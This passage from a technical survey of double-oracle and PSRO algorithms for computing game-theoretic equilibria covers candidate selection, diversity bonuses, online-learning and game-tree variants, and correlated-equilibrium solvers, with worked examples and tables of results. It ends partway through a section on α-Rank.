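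The algorithm stops when neither player has a best response outside their set, and the players' mixtures then form an equilibrium. To prove this, let L be the payoff that player 1 can guarantee with X₁, and U the lowest payoff that player 2 can hold player 1 to with X₂, so that L ≤ v ≤ U. In the first game, the unrestricted player 2 has an equilibrium mixture τ₂ that holds every strategy in X₁ to at most L. This mixture consists of best responses, so by the stopping condition it uses only strategies in X₂. In the second game, player 1 likewise has a mixture τ₁ that uses only strategies in X₁ and earns at least U against everything in X₂. When the players use τ₁ and τ₂, player 1 therefore earns at least U and at most L. Since L ≤ U, the two are equal and the exploitability is zero.

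The phrase "outside their set" matters because the search can get stuck if the oracle keeps returning a strategy already in the set, as in the earlier Rock and Paper example. McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that a learned oracle may have trouble finding a new best response when an old one is just as good.

Nobody can exactly solve a large game in which one side is unrestricted, so the second version approximates the solution. It starts from a uniform mixture, finds a best response to it, moves probability towards the strategies that do well against that response, and repeats. If the result is within ε of the true solution, exploitability can rise by at most 2ε from one round to the next. This version needs many best responses in every round (100 in the Leduc poker test). Anytime PSRO, the version for deep reinforcement learning, keeps a single response in training while the mixture shifts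 against it, and has no such guarantee. EPSRO, which doesn't use a payoff table, also approximates the solution of a game in which one side is unrestricted.

The exact version did far better than double oracle on random games with 500 strategies. In Leduc poker with exact responses, the repeated version led at first, but double oracle caught up by the end. With deep reinforcement learning, Anytime PSRO was about level with PSRO in Leduc poker but much steadier, and it was ahead in Goofspiel with 13 cards. The clearest difference was in a hill-climbing game with continuous movement, where PSRO's exploitability rose many times. PSRO took about five million training games to become less exploitable than a randomly initialised strategy, while Anytime PSRO was less exploitable than that strategy throughout.

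These comparisons break the consistency rule because they score each method on its own mixture. Anytime PSRO reports an approximation of the best mixture of its strategies, while PSRO reports a Nash mixture. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a related objection by Wang and colleagues, that population exploitability never increases, whichever solver chooses the opponents. The property that gives anytime double oracle its name is therefore a good reason to return the best mixture but not to train against it, since anyone can run ordinary double oracle and compute the best mixture at the end.

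Whether training against it helps is a question for experiments. Zhang and colleagues measured population exploitability for both methods in 13-card Goofspiel:

| Simulated steps | PSRO with Nash | Anytime PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| 19.2 million | 0.579 | 0.404 |
| 38.4 million | 0.411 | 0.223 |
| 76.8 million | 0.284 | 0.223 |
| 153.6 million | 0.193 | 0.191 |

In a comparison on equal terms, Anytime PSRO found a good set sooner but had no advantage by the end. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) extends the method by adding two strategies per round: the response to the best mixture and, according to Bighashdel and colleagues, a response to the opponent's latest strategy. They report that the second strategy improved the results.

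### Testing candidates before adding them

Anytime PSRO measures how good the current set is, but not how good it will be after the next addition. Global PSRO, by Zhang and colleagues, estimates this directly. It trains several candidates in each round and adds the one that gives the expanded set the lowest population exploitability.

Each round begins with 16 mixtures over the current set. One is the Nash mixture of the restricted game, and the algorithm draws the other 15 uniformly at random. If a mixture has a unique best response, that response is also best against all sufficiently similar mixtures, so the space of mixtures divides into regions with one best response each. With Rock and Paper in the set, for example, Scissors is the best response to any mixture that is less than one third Rock, so a random mixture has a one in three chance of leading to Scissors. A few random mixtures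 can therefore uncover most of the available responses, though they may miss one whose region is tiny.

Training 16 separate networks would take a lot of compute, so Global PSRO trains one network that takes the mixture as an input and learns to respond to all 16. It then tests each expanded set with the same repeated procedure as Anytime PSRO, again sharing one network for the best responses. After choosing the winning set, it also adds the response it trained against that set's best mixture, so every round adds two strategies.

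The test needs a correction, because a badly trained response makes a set look safer than it is. Suppose the estimated exploitability of the current set is 0.30. A candidate turns out to be useless, so the best mixture of the expanded set gives it no weight. The true figure is still 0.30, but if the response in this test is weak and earns only 0.22, the useless candidate appears to have improved the set by 0.08. Global PSRO checks how the same response does against the old best mixture. It would earn 0.22 there too, which is 0.08 less than it should, so the algorithm adds 0.08 back. The correction shrinks as the candidate's probability in the mixture grows:

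score = estimate + (1 − probability of the candidate) × (old estimate − response's payoff against the old mixture).

With exact oracles, Global PSRO still finds an equilibrium in finitely many rounds, provided that it always includes the Nash mixture and chooses that mixture's response when there is a tie. Zhang and colleagues also return to the kind of game behind their worst-case theorem. For some of these games, they prove that the expected number of strategies their method has to add is at most

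2 + 2S / (1 − (1 − c)¹⁵),

where S is the number of strategies in the equilibrium and c is a lower bound on the probability that a random mixture leads to a particular missing one. If S is 1 and c is 0.1, the bound is about 4.5. If c is 0.001, it is about 136. The theorem does not say how large c is, so the method escapes the worst case quickly only when the useful responses are reasonably easy to hit.

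The experiments used five games: Kuhn poker, Leduc poker, a small version of Liar's Dice, and Goofspiel with 5 and with 13 cards. Each method's fixed budget of simulated steps included any that it spent on testing candidates. In the largest game, the estimated population exploitabilities were:

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.056 | 0.046 |
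| PSRO with Nash | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| Anytime PSRO | 0.404 | 0.223 | 0.191 |
| PSRO with AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.188 | 0.178 |
| NeuPL with AlphaRank | 0.244 | 0.169 | 0.132 |

AlphaRank is a solver that weights strategies by how common they would be in a long-running evolutionary process. NeuPL led at the first checkpoint, but Global PSRO finished with about a third of NeuPL's exploitability and a quarter of that of PSRO with Nash. NeuPL is the most informative comparison because it shares one network between strategies, as Global PSRO does, but does not test the strategies it adds. Global PSRO had lower population exploitability than the standard solvers in every game except Kuhn poker, where plain Nash was about as good or slightly better. Kuhn poker is so small that the restricted game soon resembles the full one.

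These figures are estimates. The true population exploitability of a growing set cannot rise, but the estimate for Global PSRO rose from 0.056 at 76.8 million steps to 0.084 at 96 million, so the estimates must be off by a few hundredths at some checkpoints. Errors of that size would not close the gap to the other methods.

Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time in the four smaller games. Results were much worse when the only candidate came from Nash, and also when the algorithm trained all 16 candidates but picked one at random. Replacing the estimates with exact population exploitability helped only a little. Most of the gain comes from having several candidates and choosing well between them. The method is limited to two-player zero-sum games, because in other games population exploitability does not split into two separate problems and is much harder to estimate.

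### Bonuses for diversity

Rewarding new strategies for being different is a way to avoid redundant ones with less computation. The learner maximises its payoff against the opponent mixture plus a diversity bonus, and the methods differ mainly in how they measure diversity.

Several measures start from the payoff table. Effective diversity, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced along with rectified Nash, is the sum of all winning payoffs, each weighted by the probability that the equilibrium draws that pair of strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, the three winning pairs each have a payoff of 1 and a probability of 1/9, so the effective diversity is ⅓.

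Perez-Nieves and colleagues proposed a second measure, expected cardinality, in 2021. It is the average size of a subset drawn by a determinantal point process, a random procedure that tends to avoid picking similar items together. If M is the payoff table and λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ, expected cardinality is the sum of λᵢ/(1 + λᵢ). Strategies with nearly identical payoffs add little to it. A third measure, from *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity*, is the distance between a new strategy's payoffs and the closest payoffs that a mixture of existing strategies could achieve. The paper's separate measure of behaviour compares the situations that strategies reach and the actions they take there.

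All three payoff measures reward a wider spread of payoffs, but a wider spread need not bring the players closer to an equilibrium. Take rock-paper-scissors with the extra move that earns 0.4 against each of the others, so that the equilibrium is to always play the extra move. The set contains Rock and Paper, and there is room for one more:

| Measure | After adding Scissors | After adding the extra move |
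|---|---|---|
| Distance of the new payoffs from the old ones | 2.12 | 0.71 |
| Expected cardinality | 1.50 | 1.14 |
| Effective diversity | 0.33 | 0 |
| Population exploitability (sum of regrets) | 0.8 | 0 |

Every diversity measure favours Scissors. But Rock, Paper and Scissors all lose to the extra move by 0.4, so no mixture of them has an exploitability below 0.8, the same minimum as for Rock and Paper alone. The extra move solves the game, yet by two of the three table-based measures it leaves the set less diverse than Scissors would. It also gives the set no effective diversity, because the equilibrium uses only one strategy. The example shows only that the bonus can favour the wrong strategy. Since the bonus is only part of the learner's objective, a search that added Scissors could still find the extra move in the next round.

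Yao, Liu and colleagues made this criticism of the earlier measures in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (2023), and they measure diversity by the strategies rather than their payoffs. The policy hull of a set is everything the player could do by mixing its strategies, and the bonus rewards a new strategy for being far from the hull. To estimate this distance during training, the algorithm samples strategies from the hull and compares their move probabilities with the learner's. A set whose hull contains another set's hull cannot have higher population exploitability, by the same argument as before.

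They also prove that the hull keeps growing until the population exploitability is zero. Until then, some best response lies outside the hull. It earns more than any strategy inside and also receives the bonus, so the learner's optimal choice is always outside. Double oracle with exact responses already has this guarantee, so the proof shows that the bonus does not prevent convergence, but not that the bonus speeds it up. A larger hull also does not indicate which addition is best. In a one-move game like the one above, Scissors and the extra move are equally different from Rock and Paper.

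The comparison by Zhang and colleagues in 13-card Goofspiel gives mixed evidence. It shows the estimated population exploitability for four solvers, each with and without the policy-space bonus:

| Solver | 19.2 million steps, no bonus | With bonus | 153.6 million steps, no bonus | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| Uniform | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |
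| AlphaRank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |

The bonus made every solver worse at the start, when a learner rewarded for being different loses some strength against its opponents. By the end it had helped three of the four, most of all the uniform solver, which otherwise often finds the same response repeatedly. The differences for Nash and AlphaRank are small enough to be noise.

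Zhang and colleagues then combined the two approaches, using bonuses of different sizes to generate candidates for Global PSRO and population exploitability to choose between them. This clearly improved the results in Leduc poker, but the improvements in the other games were slight or inconsistent.

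## Versions built on online learning and on game trees

Even with better choices of which strategies to add, double oracle still solves a new restricted game in every round, and it still adds complete plans for the whole game, of which there can be exponentially many. Online versions replace each exact solution with a series of small adjustments and have a known convergence rate. Versions that work on the game tree add individual actions instead of complete plans, which limits the number of rounds to a polynomial in the size of the tree.

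### Multiplicative weights

Online learning is the study of repeated decisions in which a player sees after each step how well every option would have done. One of its standard methods, multiplicative weights, starts every strategy with a weight of 1. At each step the player picks a strategy with probability proportional to its weight, then multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(η · payoff), where η is a small positive number called the learning rate. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, with η = 0.5, the probability of Paper rises from 0.33 to 0.51 after one step and 0.87 after four.

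In this field, regret is a running total. After T steps, player i's cumulative regret is the payoff that the best single strategy would have earned over all the steps, minus what the player did earn:

Rᵢ = max over s of Σₜ uᵢ(s, σ₋ᵢᵗ) − Σₜ uᵢ(σᵗ),

where σᵗ is the profile at step t. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player with n strategies and a suitable η has a cumulative regret of at most √(T ln n / 2), whatever the opponent does. The regret per step therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

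In a two-player zero-sum game, this total determines exploitability. Let σ̄₁ and σ̄₂ be the players' mixtures averaged over all T steps. A strategy's average payoff against the opponent's successive mixtures equals its payoff against their average, so

R₁/T = max over s of u₁(s, σ̄₂) − player 1's average payoff,

and the same holds for player 2. The two average payoffs cancel when the equations are added, which leaves

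exploitability(σ̄₁, σ̄₂) = (R₁ + R₂)/T.

With 1,000 strategies per player, 10,000 steps guarantee an exploitability of at most 0.037. But every step updates the weight of every strategy, which is impossible when there are trillions of them.

### Online Double Oracle

*Online Double Oracle* runs multiplicative weights on a small, growing strategy set. At each step, a player makes one update and then computes the best response in the full game to the opponent's average mixture since the set last grew. If that response is new, the player adds it and resets all weights to be equal. Ordinary double oracle could also solve its restricted games with multiplicative weights, but it would run thousands of updates before each addition.

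If the sets finally contain k₁ and k₂ strategies, the exploitability of the average mixtures after T steps is at most

√(k₁ ln k₁ / 2T) + √(k₂ ln k₂ / 2T).

The proof divides the run into windows, the stretches between one addition and the next. While a player has i strategies, for Tᵢ steps, its regret against those strategies is at most √(Tᵢ ln i / 2). This also covers strategies outside the set, because if one of them had done better over the window, the oracle would have found it and the window would have ended. (The last step of each window is an exception, but it adds at most 1 to the total.) Summing over the windows gives at most

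√(T · (ln 1 + ln 2 + … + ln k) / 2) ≤ √(T k ln k / 2).

A player who had all k strategies from the start would have a bound of √(T ln k / 2). The extra factor of √k comes from restarting, since the player has to relearn in every window which of its old strategies are good. With 100 strategies per player, the bound on exploitability after 100,000 steps is 0.096 with restarts and 0.0096 without. Reaching the lower bound with restarts takes 100 times as many steps.

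The rate is useful only if k, the number of strategies the algorithm adds, stays small. The paper reports equilibria for fifteen payoff tables from games such as Connect Four, Go on a 3-by-3 board and StarCraft. None used more than 27 strategies, though most of the tables had around 1,000. But the algorithm can add many strategies even when the equilibrium uses few, as the bigger-number game showed.

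The regret bound also holds against opponents who play badly. An equilibrium player breaks even against someone who always plays Rock, while an online learner shifts to Paper. The paper tested this in Kuhn and Leduc poker against an opponent limited to 20 pure strategies. The online version soon earned more than PSRO, whose payoff hardly changed. *The Hidden Game Problem* (2025) uses a variant of the loop to limit swap regret, a stricter measure in which a player can, in hindsight, replace each strategy it used with its own substitute.

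The online algorithm converged in fewer steps than double oracle and plain multiplicative weights on almost all of the fifteen tables. Counting steps favours the online algorithm, because it calls an oracle at every step. In the poker tests, which were measured in best-response calls instead, it still needed fewer calls than the PSRO methods. For oracles that take a lot of computation, the paper gives a version that adds a strategy only when the gain over the current window exceeds a threshold. This adds (√k₁ + √k₂)/√T to the bound.

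### Virtual Double Oracle

Restarting discards information that is easy to keep. In Virtual Double Oracle, Wang and colleagues at the London School of Economics give each new strategy the weight it would have had if the player had known it from the first step. This seems to require replaying the whole history. But payoffs are linear in the opponent's mixture, so a strategy's total payoff over the first τ steps is

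Σₜ u(s, σᵗ) = τ · u(s, σ̄),

where σᵗ is the opponent's mixture at step t and σ̄ is its average so far. The missing weight is therefore exp(η τ u(s, σ̄)), and one payoff calculation is enough to find it.

Suppose a player has two strategies with weights 2 and 1, and the formula gives a new strategy a weight of 3. The player now plays the three strategies with probabilities ⅓, ⅙ and ½, so the old strategies keep their 2-to-1 ratio. A restart would give all three strategies a probability of ⅓.

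The regret bound contains a term for each added strategy, and the term depends on how much the addition changes the total weight. Here the total goes from 3 to 6, so the term is ln(6/3) = ln 2, about 0.69. In general, a new strategy that takes a share q of the play adds a term of ln(1/(1 − q)). If no new strategy's share is too close to 1, the terms sum to at most some constant c times k, and the exploitability bound is proportional to √(k/T) instead of √(k ln k / T).

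On the same payoff scale, the new bound replaces ln k with c, so it is better only when c is smaller than ln k. The largest values of c that Wang and colleagues measured were 0.7 in Kuhn poker, 1.0 in Leduc poker, and between 2.8 and 4.0 in random matrix games with 25 to 250 strategies, while ln 100 is 4.6. The theoretical gain is therefore clear in poker but slight in the random games. These measurements used a fixed learning rate, not the one the theorem prescribes, and nobody has proved that c stays this low in general.

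The bound also covers only deviations to strategies already in the set. In the bigger-number game, a player who has found the numbers 0 to 9 could have almost no regret relative to them and still lose heavily to an opponent who plays 10. Online Double Oracle's bound, by contrast, applies to the full game.

The exponent η τ u(s, σ̄) grows with the number of steps, so late in a run almost all the weight can land on one strategy. A discounted version divides the exponent by a number β when it recalculates the weights. Setting β = 1 gives the exact historical weights, and a very large β gives a uniform restart. The researchers compared the options in six games, five of which appear below. The figures show exploitability, measured as the average of the two players' regrets, after 200 best-response checks per player, with payoffs scaled to at most 1. In the "altered" columns, the oracle replaced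 a tenth of its actions at random to imitate imperfect training.

| Game | Restart | Virtual | Best discount | Double oracle | Restart, altered | Virtual, altered | Best discount, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 0.0019 | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0 | 0.0039 | 0.0016 | 0.0005 |
| Leduc poker | 0.014 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 0.172 | 0.130 | 0.113 | 0.012 | 0.208 | 0.300 | 0.155 |
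| Colonel Blotto | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.026 | 0.091 | 0.006 |
| Liar's Dice | 0.333 | 0.249 | 0.248 | 0.104 | 0.320 | 0.415 | 0.262 |

With exact responses, historical weights did better than restarting in every game except Colonel Blotto, where they were more than three times worse. With altered responses, they did worse than restarting in every game tested except Kuhn poker, probably because they rely too heavily on early, poor strategies. Adding a discount fixed this, but the researchers picked the best β for each game after seeing the results, and the chosen values ranged from 2 to 50. Their restart baseline also differs from the published Online Double Oracle because the baseline responds to the opponent's average over the whole run.

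Ordinary double oracle did best in every game. It solves each restricted game exactly, which is easy when the sets hold a few hundred strategies. The case for online learning is therefore strongest where exact solving is impractical, and these experiments did not reach that scale.

### Whole plans or single actions

In every method described so far, each player draws one whole strategy before the game begins. *XDO* gives a small example of the waste this can cause. Player 1 chooses one of two tables, both players see the choice, and they play rock-paper-scissors there. Player 1 has six pure strategies, and Player 2 has nine because each must include a move for both tables.

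Player 2 can play an equilibrium by mixing three of its nine strategies with equal probability: Rock at both tables, Paper at both and Scissors at both. Yet in 150 runs from random starts, double oracle added all nine in 122 runs and all six of player 1's strategies in every run. If player 1's current mixture never goes to the second table, player 2's best response can play any move there, and player 1's next response exploits that move.

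The alternative is to restrict actions. At each decision point (a situation that a player can tell apart from others), the restricted game allows any action that some strategy in the set takes there. If player 2's set contains only the three strategies above, player 2 can already choose any move at each table independently, and so can play all nine strategies. With ten tables, player 2 has 59,049 pure strategies but only 30 actions to discover.

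In a game where players remember what they have seen and done, a player loses nothing by randomising separately at each decision point instead of mixing over whole strategies. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that every strategy of either kind has an equivalent of the other kind.

### Sequence-form double oracle

Early attempts to use double oracle on game trees stored whole strategies. Brendan McMahan and Geoffrey Gordon limited the memory this takes by discarding the least-used strategies and adding the average of everything discarded. According to *An Exact Double-Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information* (Bošanský, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2014), that version could take several hours to reach a small error even in a small game.

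Bošanský and colleagues instead used sequences, which are ordered lists of one player's actions, such as "bet, then call". Each player has at most about as many sequences as the tree has positions, and a linear program can find an equilibrium with one variable per sequence. The variable r(σ) is the probability that the player makes all the choices in sequence σ, given that the opponent's play allows it. The empty sequence has probability 1, and at each decision point that follows σ, the probabilities of the sequences that extend σ by one action must add up to r(σ).

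The algorithm allows only some sequences, solves the smaller program, searches the full tree for best responses, and adds their sequences. Two complications arise because a sequence does not specify what to do everywhere:

- The solution may leave some decision points without a plan. The algorithm fills these with a default rule, such as always taking the first available action.
- A player may reach a position where the opponent has no allowed action yet. The algorithm treats it as a temporary end of the game. Its payoff is what would happen if the player due to move followed the default rule and the other player responded as well as possible.

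In the example with two tables, suppose player 1 can already play Paper at the second table, but player 2 has no allowed move there and defaults to Rock. The temporary payoff is a loss of 1 for player 2. This is a pessimistic bound because player 2 could do better, so player 2's oracle can improve on it by choosing Scissors. With an optimistic value, the oracle might not add Scissors even when player 2 needs it.

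The number of sequences limits the number of rounds, by the same counting argument as for ordinary double oracle. On patrolling games, tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, and simplified poker, the algorithm used only a fraction of the sequences. It saved memory even when the equilibria used many sequences, but it saved much time only when they used few.

### XDO and the cost of a round

XDO adds the best response's action at every decision point, including those that the current play never reaches. It therefore needs no temporary payoffs, but its restricted game grows faster. A best response that beats the restricted equilibrium must use an action that the restricted game does not yet allow, and adding that action brings at least one new situation into the restricted game. The number of rounds therefore cannot exceed the number of situations in the full game, counting those where the game ends.

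XDO often needs far fewer rounds than this, because one best response can add actions in many places at once. Suppose chance picks one of k identical games, in each of which the players choose among n actions and player 1 wants to choose the same action as player 2. XDO finishes within 2n rounds, however large k is. With three actions and ten games, that limit is six rounds, compared with 118,098 for double oracle on whole strategies. If the payoffs of the ten games differ slightly, double oracle on whole strategies needs at least 21 rounds in some cases. In Leduc poker with exact oracles, XDO was less exploitable after 7 rounds than PSRO after 150.

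But each round of XDO takes more computation than a round of PSRO. XDO solves its restricted game with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which runs a small regret-minimising learner at every decision point and passes through the whole restricted tree at each step. CFR's general guarantee is that it reaches an error of ε in about A S²/ε² passes for a game with S decision points and A actions at each, and each pass visits up to S decision points. PSRO's payoff table is much smaller at first but can grow exponentially, while XDO's restricted game never becomes larger than the full game.

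A limit on rounds therefore does not limit the total work. *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* (Tang, Dinh and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version of XDO that halves its error threshold each time the restricted game grows. Guaranteeing half the error takes four times as many passes, so ten expansions multiply the passes needed by about a million. The total work can be exponential in the number of decision points. However, the tabular experiments in the XDO paper lowered the threshold by only 2% per round. By the same calculation, ten expansions then multiply the passes by 1.5, and a hundred by 57.

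Periodic Double Oracle, the remedy that Tang and colleagues propose, runs CFR for a fixed number c of passes and then checks the best responses. If they contain a new action, the restricted game grows and CFR restarts. Otherwise CFR continues from where it was. After about A S²/ε² passes, the solution of a restricted game is accurate to within ε, and if the next check finds no new action, that solution is also an ε-equilibrium of the full game. Each restricted game therefore needs at most about that many passes, plus those until the next check. The game expands at most S times, so the total work is polynomial.

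The best interval depends on the game. In Leduc poker, checking every 50 or 100 passes worked much better than checking after every pass. With c = 50, the method clearly beat XDO in Leduc poker and was slightly ahead of CFR on the full game late in the run. It led by a wide margin in a version of Leduc poker with duplicate actions. CFR wastes time on these duplicates, most of which double oracle never adds. Such games favor double oracle by design. The XDO paper also used them, and found that XDO's advantage over CFR shrank when the oracle chose among tied actions at random.

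Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle in Extensive-Form Games*, choose the interval between best-response checks separately for each restricted game. They balance the extra best responses that frequent checks require against the extra passes that infrequent checks spend on a restricted game that is about to change. Their bound depends on the size of the final restricted game instead of the full tree. They also carry over what CFR has learned when the game grows, much as Virtual Double Oracle does for multiplicative weights. In a variant of Kuhn poker, this made the solution up to 10⁸ times less exploitable, though Kuhn poker is a tiny game in which any good method soon brings exploitability close to zero.

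The XDO paper offers a version with neural networks for games too large to store as a tree. At each decision point the player chooses one of the stored networks and lets it pick the next move, so the method also works when actions are continuous. This version did better than PSRO in a game with 16-dimensional actions, but solving the restricted game also requires learning, and the researchers increased the training time for that step by half in every round of those tests. Neither the oracle nor the solver had a guarantee, and each method ran with only three random seeds.

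### Empirical games as trees

These tree methods all need the rules of the full game. An analyst with only a simulator usually builds a payoff table, which ignores the order of moves and what players saw before each move. Christine Konicki and Michael Wellman have developed a version that stores the empirical game as a tree, along with a form of PSRO that works with it.

A game tree lets the analyst rule out some implausible equilibria. Suppose a firm decides whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the established firm earns 2. If it enters, the established firm can start a price war, which costs each firm 1, or share the market, which earns each firm 1. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the established firm would respond to entry with a price war. But once the newcomer has entered, the established firm does better by sharing the market, so the threat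 is not credible. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such threats by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that is a self-contained game.

The difference affects which strategies PSRO finds. The newcomer's best response to the threat is to stay out, so the search may never produce a strategy for competing after entry. Konicki and Wellman found that, in several kinds of game, tree-based PSRO converged faster to a good empirical game when it responded to subgame-perfect equilibria.

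Subgame perfection rules out few strategies when players cannot tell where they are in the game tree, because the tree then contains few self-contained games. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) therefore uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which gives each player a strategy and, at every decision point, beliefs, which are probabilities for the positions the player might be in. The strategy must be optimal given those beliefs, and the beliefs must follow Bayes' rule at every decision point the strategies reach.

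Bayes' rule doesn't determine beliefs at points that play never reaches. Suppose player 1 is expected to choose a, and player 2 moves only after b or c, without knowing which was chosen. If player 2 gets to move, the expected play gives no reason to think b more likely than c. Konicki and colleagues use the economist Giacomo Bonanno's definition, which requires a single ranking of all positions by plausibility. An action that a strategy uses leaves plausibility unchanged, and an unused action lowers it. Beliefs at each decision point put weight only on the most plausible positions there.

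PBE-CFR adapts CFR to minimise regret at each decision point under the current beliefs while keeping those beliefs consistent with the strategies. There is a proof that it is correct for two-player zero-sum games, but only experimental evidence for other two-player games, where it gave good approximations in reasonable time. Within tree-based PSRO, responding to perfect Bayesian equilibria produced better empirical games than responding to ordinary Nash equilibria when the information structure was complex. How fast regret fell also depended on how much of the players' information the empirical tree left out.

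## Games with many players or partly shared interests

The double oracle loop still ends at an equilibrium in finite games with more than two players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero. The earlier argument, that a round with no new best responses has reached an equilibrium of the full game, does not depend on the number of players or how far their interests conflict.

These games have no single value, so best-response payoffs no longer give the bounds U and L. The sum of the players' regrets still measures how close a profile is to equilibrium, but equilibria can differ in payoff, so a profile with zero total regret may have lower payoffs than another equilibrium. If players follow different equilibria, the resulting profile may not be an equilibrium.

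Solving the restricted game is also harder. A linear program can solve a two-player zero-sum game, but Marris, Muller and colleagues (2021) note in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* that finding a Nash equilibrium is intractable in general. They cite a 2009 proof that the problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD, which includes finding fixed points of continuous functions.

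### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose to hunt stag or hare. They catch a stag, worth 4 to each of them, only if both hunt it. Either can catch a hare, worth 3, without help. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

The stag hunt has three equilibria. In the first, both players hunt stag, and a player who switched to hare would earn 3 instead of 4. In the second, both hunt hare, and a player who switched to stag would earn nothing. In the third, each hunts stag with probability ¾ and earns 3 on average. If one player follows the stag equilibrium and the other the hare equilibrium, the stag hunter earns 0 and would do better by hunting hare. In a two-player zero-sum game, combining one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the other player's strategy from another would also give an equilibrium.

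Suppose both players start with Hare. Each player's best response in the full game is Hare, which is already in the set, so double oracle stops in the first round without adding Stag. If both start with Stag, it also stops in the first round, and each earns 4 instead of 3. If one starts with Stag and the other with Hare, each oracle returns the strategy its player lacks. Both sets are then complete, and the outcome depends on which of the three equilibria the solver returns.

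Double oracle can stop at Hare even with exact best responses and exact payoffs. Hare has zero regret in the full game, so Hare alone and Stag alone have the same population exploitability. Changing the meta-strategy solver does not help, because a set with one strategy allows only one mixture. Starting from several strategies can bring Stag into the set, but the solver must then choose the better equilibrium. Wang and Wellman (2024), in *Generalized Response Objectives for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, observe that the starting strategies and the rule for breaking ties almost completely determine which equilibrium double oracle finds.

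In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is worse for both than cooperation. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives a version in which the only equilibrium pays the two players a total of 2, while cooperation would pay them 6. A designer who asks for an equilibrium is therefore choosing the smaller total, perhaps without realising it.

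### Correlated equilibrium as the target

Marris and colleagues argue for replacing Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A trusted device draws a whole profile from a distribution σ that everyone knows, and privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying:

Σ σ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0 for every player i, recommendation sᵢ and alternative s′ᵢ,

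where the sum is over the other players' strategies s₋ᵢ.

In one example, two drivers meet at a junction and can each go or wait. Suppose each driver gets −10 from a crash, 1 from going while the other waits, and 0 from waiting. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver goes with probability 1/11. On average, they crash in 1 of every 121 meetings and both wait in 100 of them, and each driver's expected payoff is 0. If a traffic light instead picks one driver at random to go, with equal probability, each gets ½ on average. Each driver knows that the other has been given the opposite signal, so neither gains by disobeying if the other obeys.

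A coarse correlated equilibrium requires only that no player can gain by ignoring the device altogether. A player might still gain by disobeying a particular recommendation. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse one. Both sets of conditions are linear in σ, so a linear program can find either kind of equilibrium for any number of players, though the table of profiles still grows quickly as players are added.

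Joint PSRO (JPSRO), the algorithm Marris and colleagues propose, uses such a distribution over profiles in place of separate mixtures. It has two versions, with different oracles:

- The coarse version trains one response per player, against the distribution of the other players' strategies.
- The stricter version trains a response for each strategy that the device might recommend to a player, against what the others are likely to be doing given that recommendation. It can therefore add many strategies in a round.

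Each version converges to its own kind of equilibrium of the full game if the solver returns that kind for the restricted game. The proof is similar to the one for double oracle, and the process takes exponential time in the worst case.

A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the device still needs a rule for choosing one. Maximising the players' total payoff is a linear program, but several distributions may give the same maximum. Marris and colleagues prefer the correlated equilibrium with the highest Gini impurity, 1 − Σ σ(s)², which spreads probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. This equilibrium is always unique, and a quadratic program finds it in time polynomial in the size of the table.

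A unique solution can still give the players low payoffs. In the stag hunt with both strategies available, the maximum-Gini solution puts probability 15/36 on both hunting stag, 11/36 on both hunting hare and 5/36 on each mismatch. Each hunter then earns 3, the same as from always hunting hare. Maximising total payoff would instead have both hunt stag. But if both players' strategy sets contain only Hare, JPSRO stops under either rule, because it too adds a strategy only when a player can gain by deviating alone.

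The tests used exact oracles and small games to isolate the effect of the solver. In three-player Kuhn poker, several solvers reached a coarse correlated equilibrium to within numerical accuracy. In Trade Comm, where two players share a payoff and have to find a compatible trade, every exact coarse-equilibrium solver reached the best possible total payoff, but the traditional PSRO solvers did not. JPSRO also found the best value in Sheriff, a negotiation between a smuggler and an inspector who may take bribes. Marris and colleagues warn that solvers that maximise total payoff have to pick at random among tied solutions to avoid getting stuck.

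### α-Rank and an oracle to match it

Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, argue for α-Rank, the solver based on long-run evolution. α-Rank starts from a graph with a point for every pure profile. An arrow leads from one profile to another if they differ in a single player's strategy and that player gains from the change. A random walk follows the arrows, with a small chance of going backwards, and α-Rank weights each profile by the share of time the walk spends there. Almost all the weight falls on sink components, which are groups of profiles that the arrows lead into but not out of.

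This distribution is unique, and solving a system of linear equations finds it for any number of players. It need not be a Nash equilibrium. In the stag hunt, both players choosing Stag is one sink component, and both choosing Hare is another.

Ordinary best responses can miss the strategies that α-Rank favours. Muller and colleagues show this with a symmetric zero-sum game, here with numbers filled in for the row player's payoffs:

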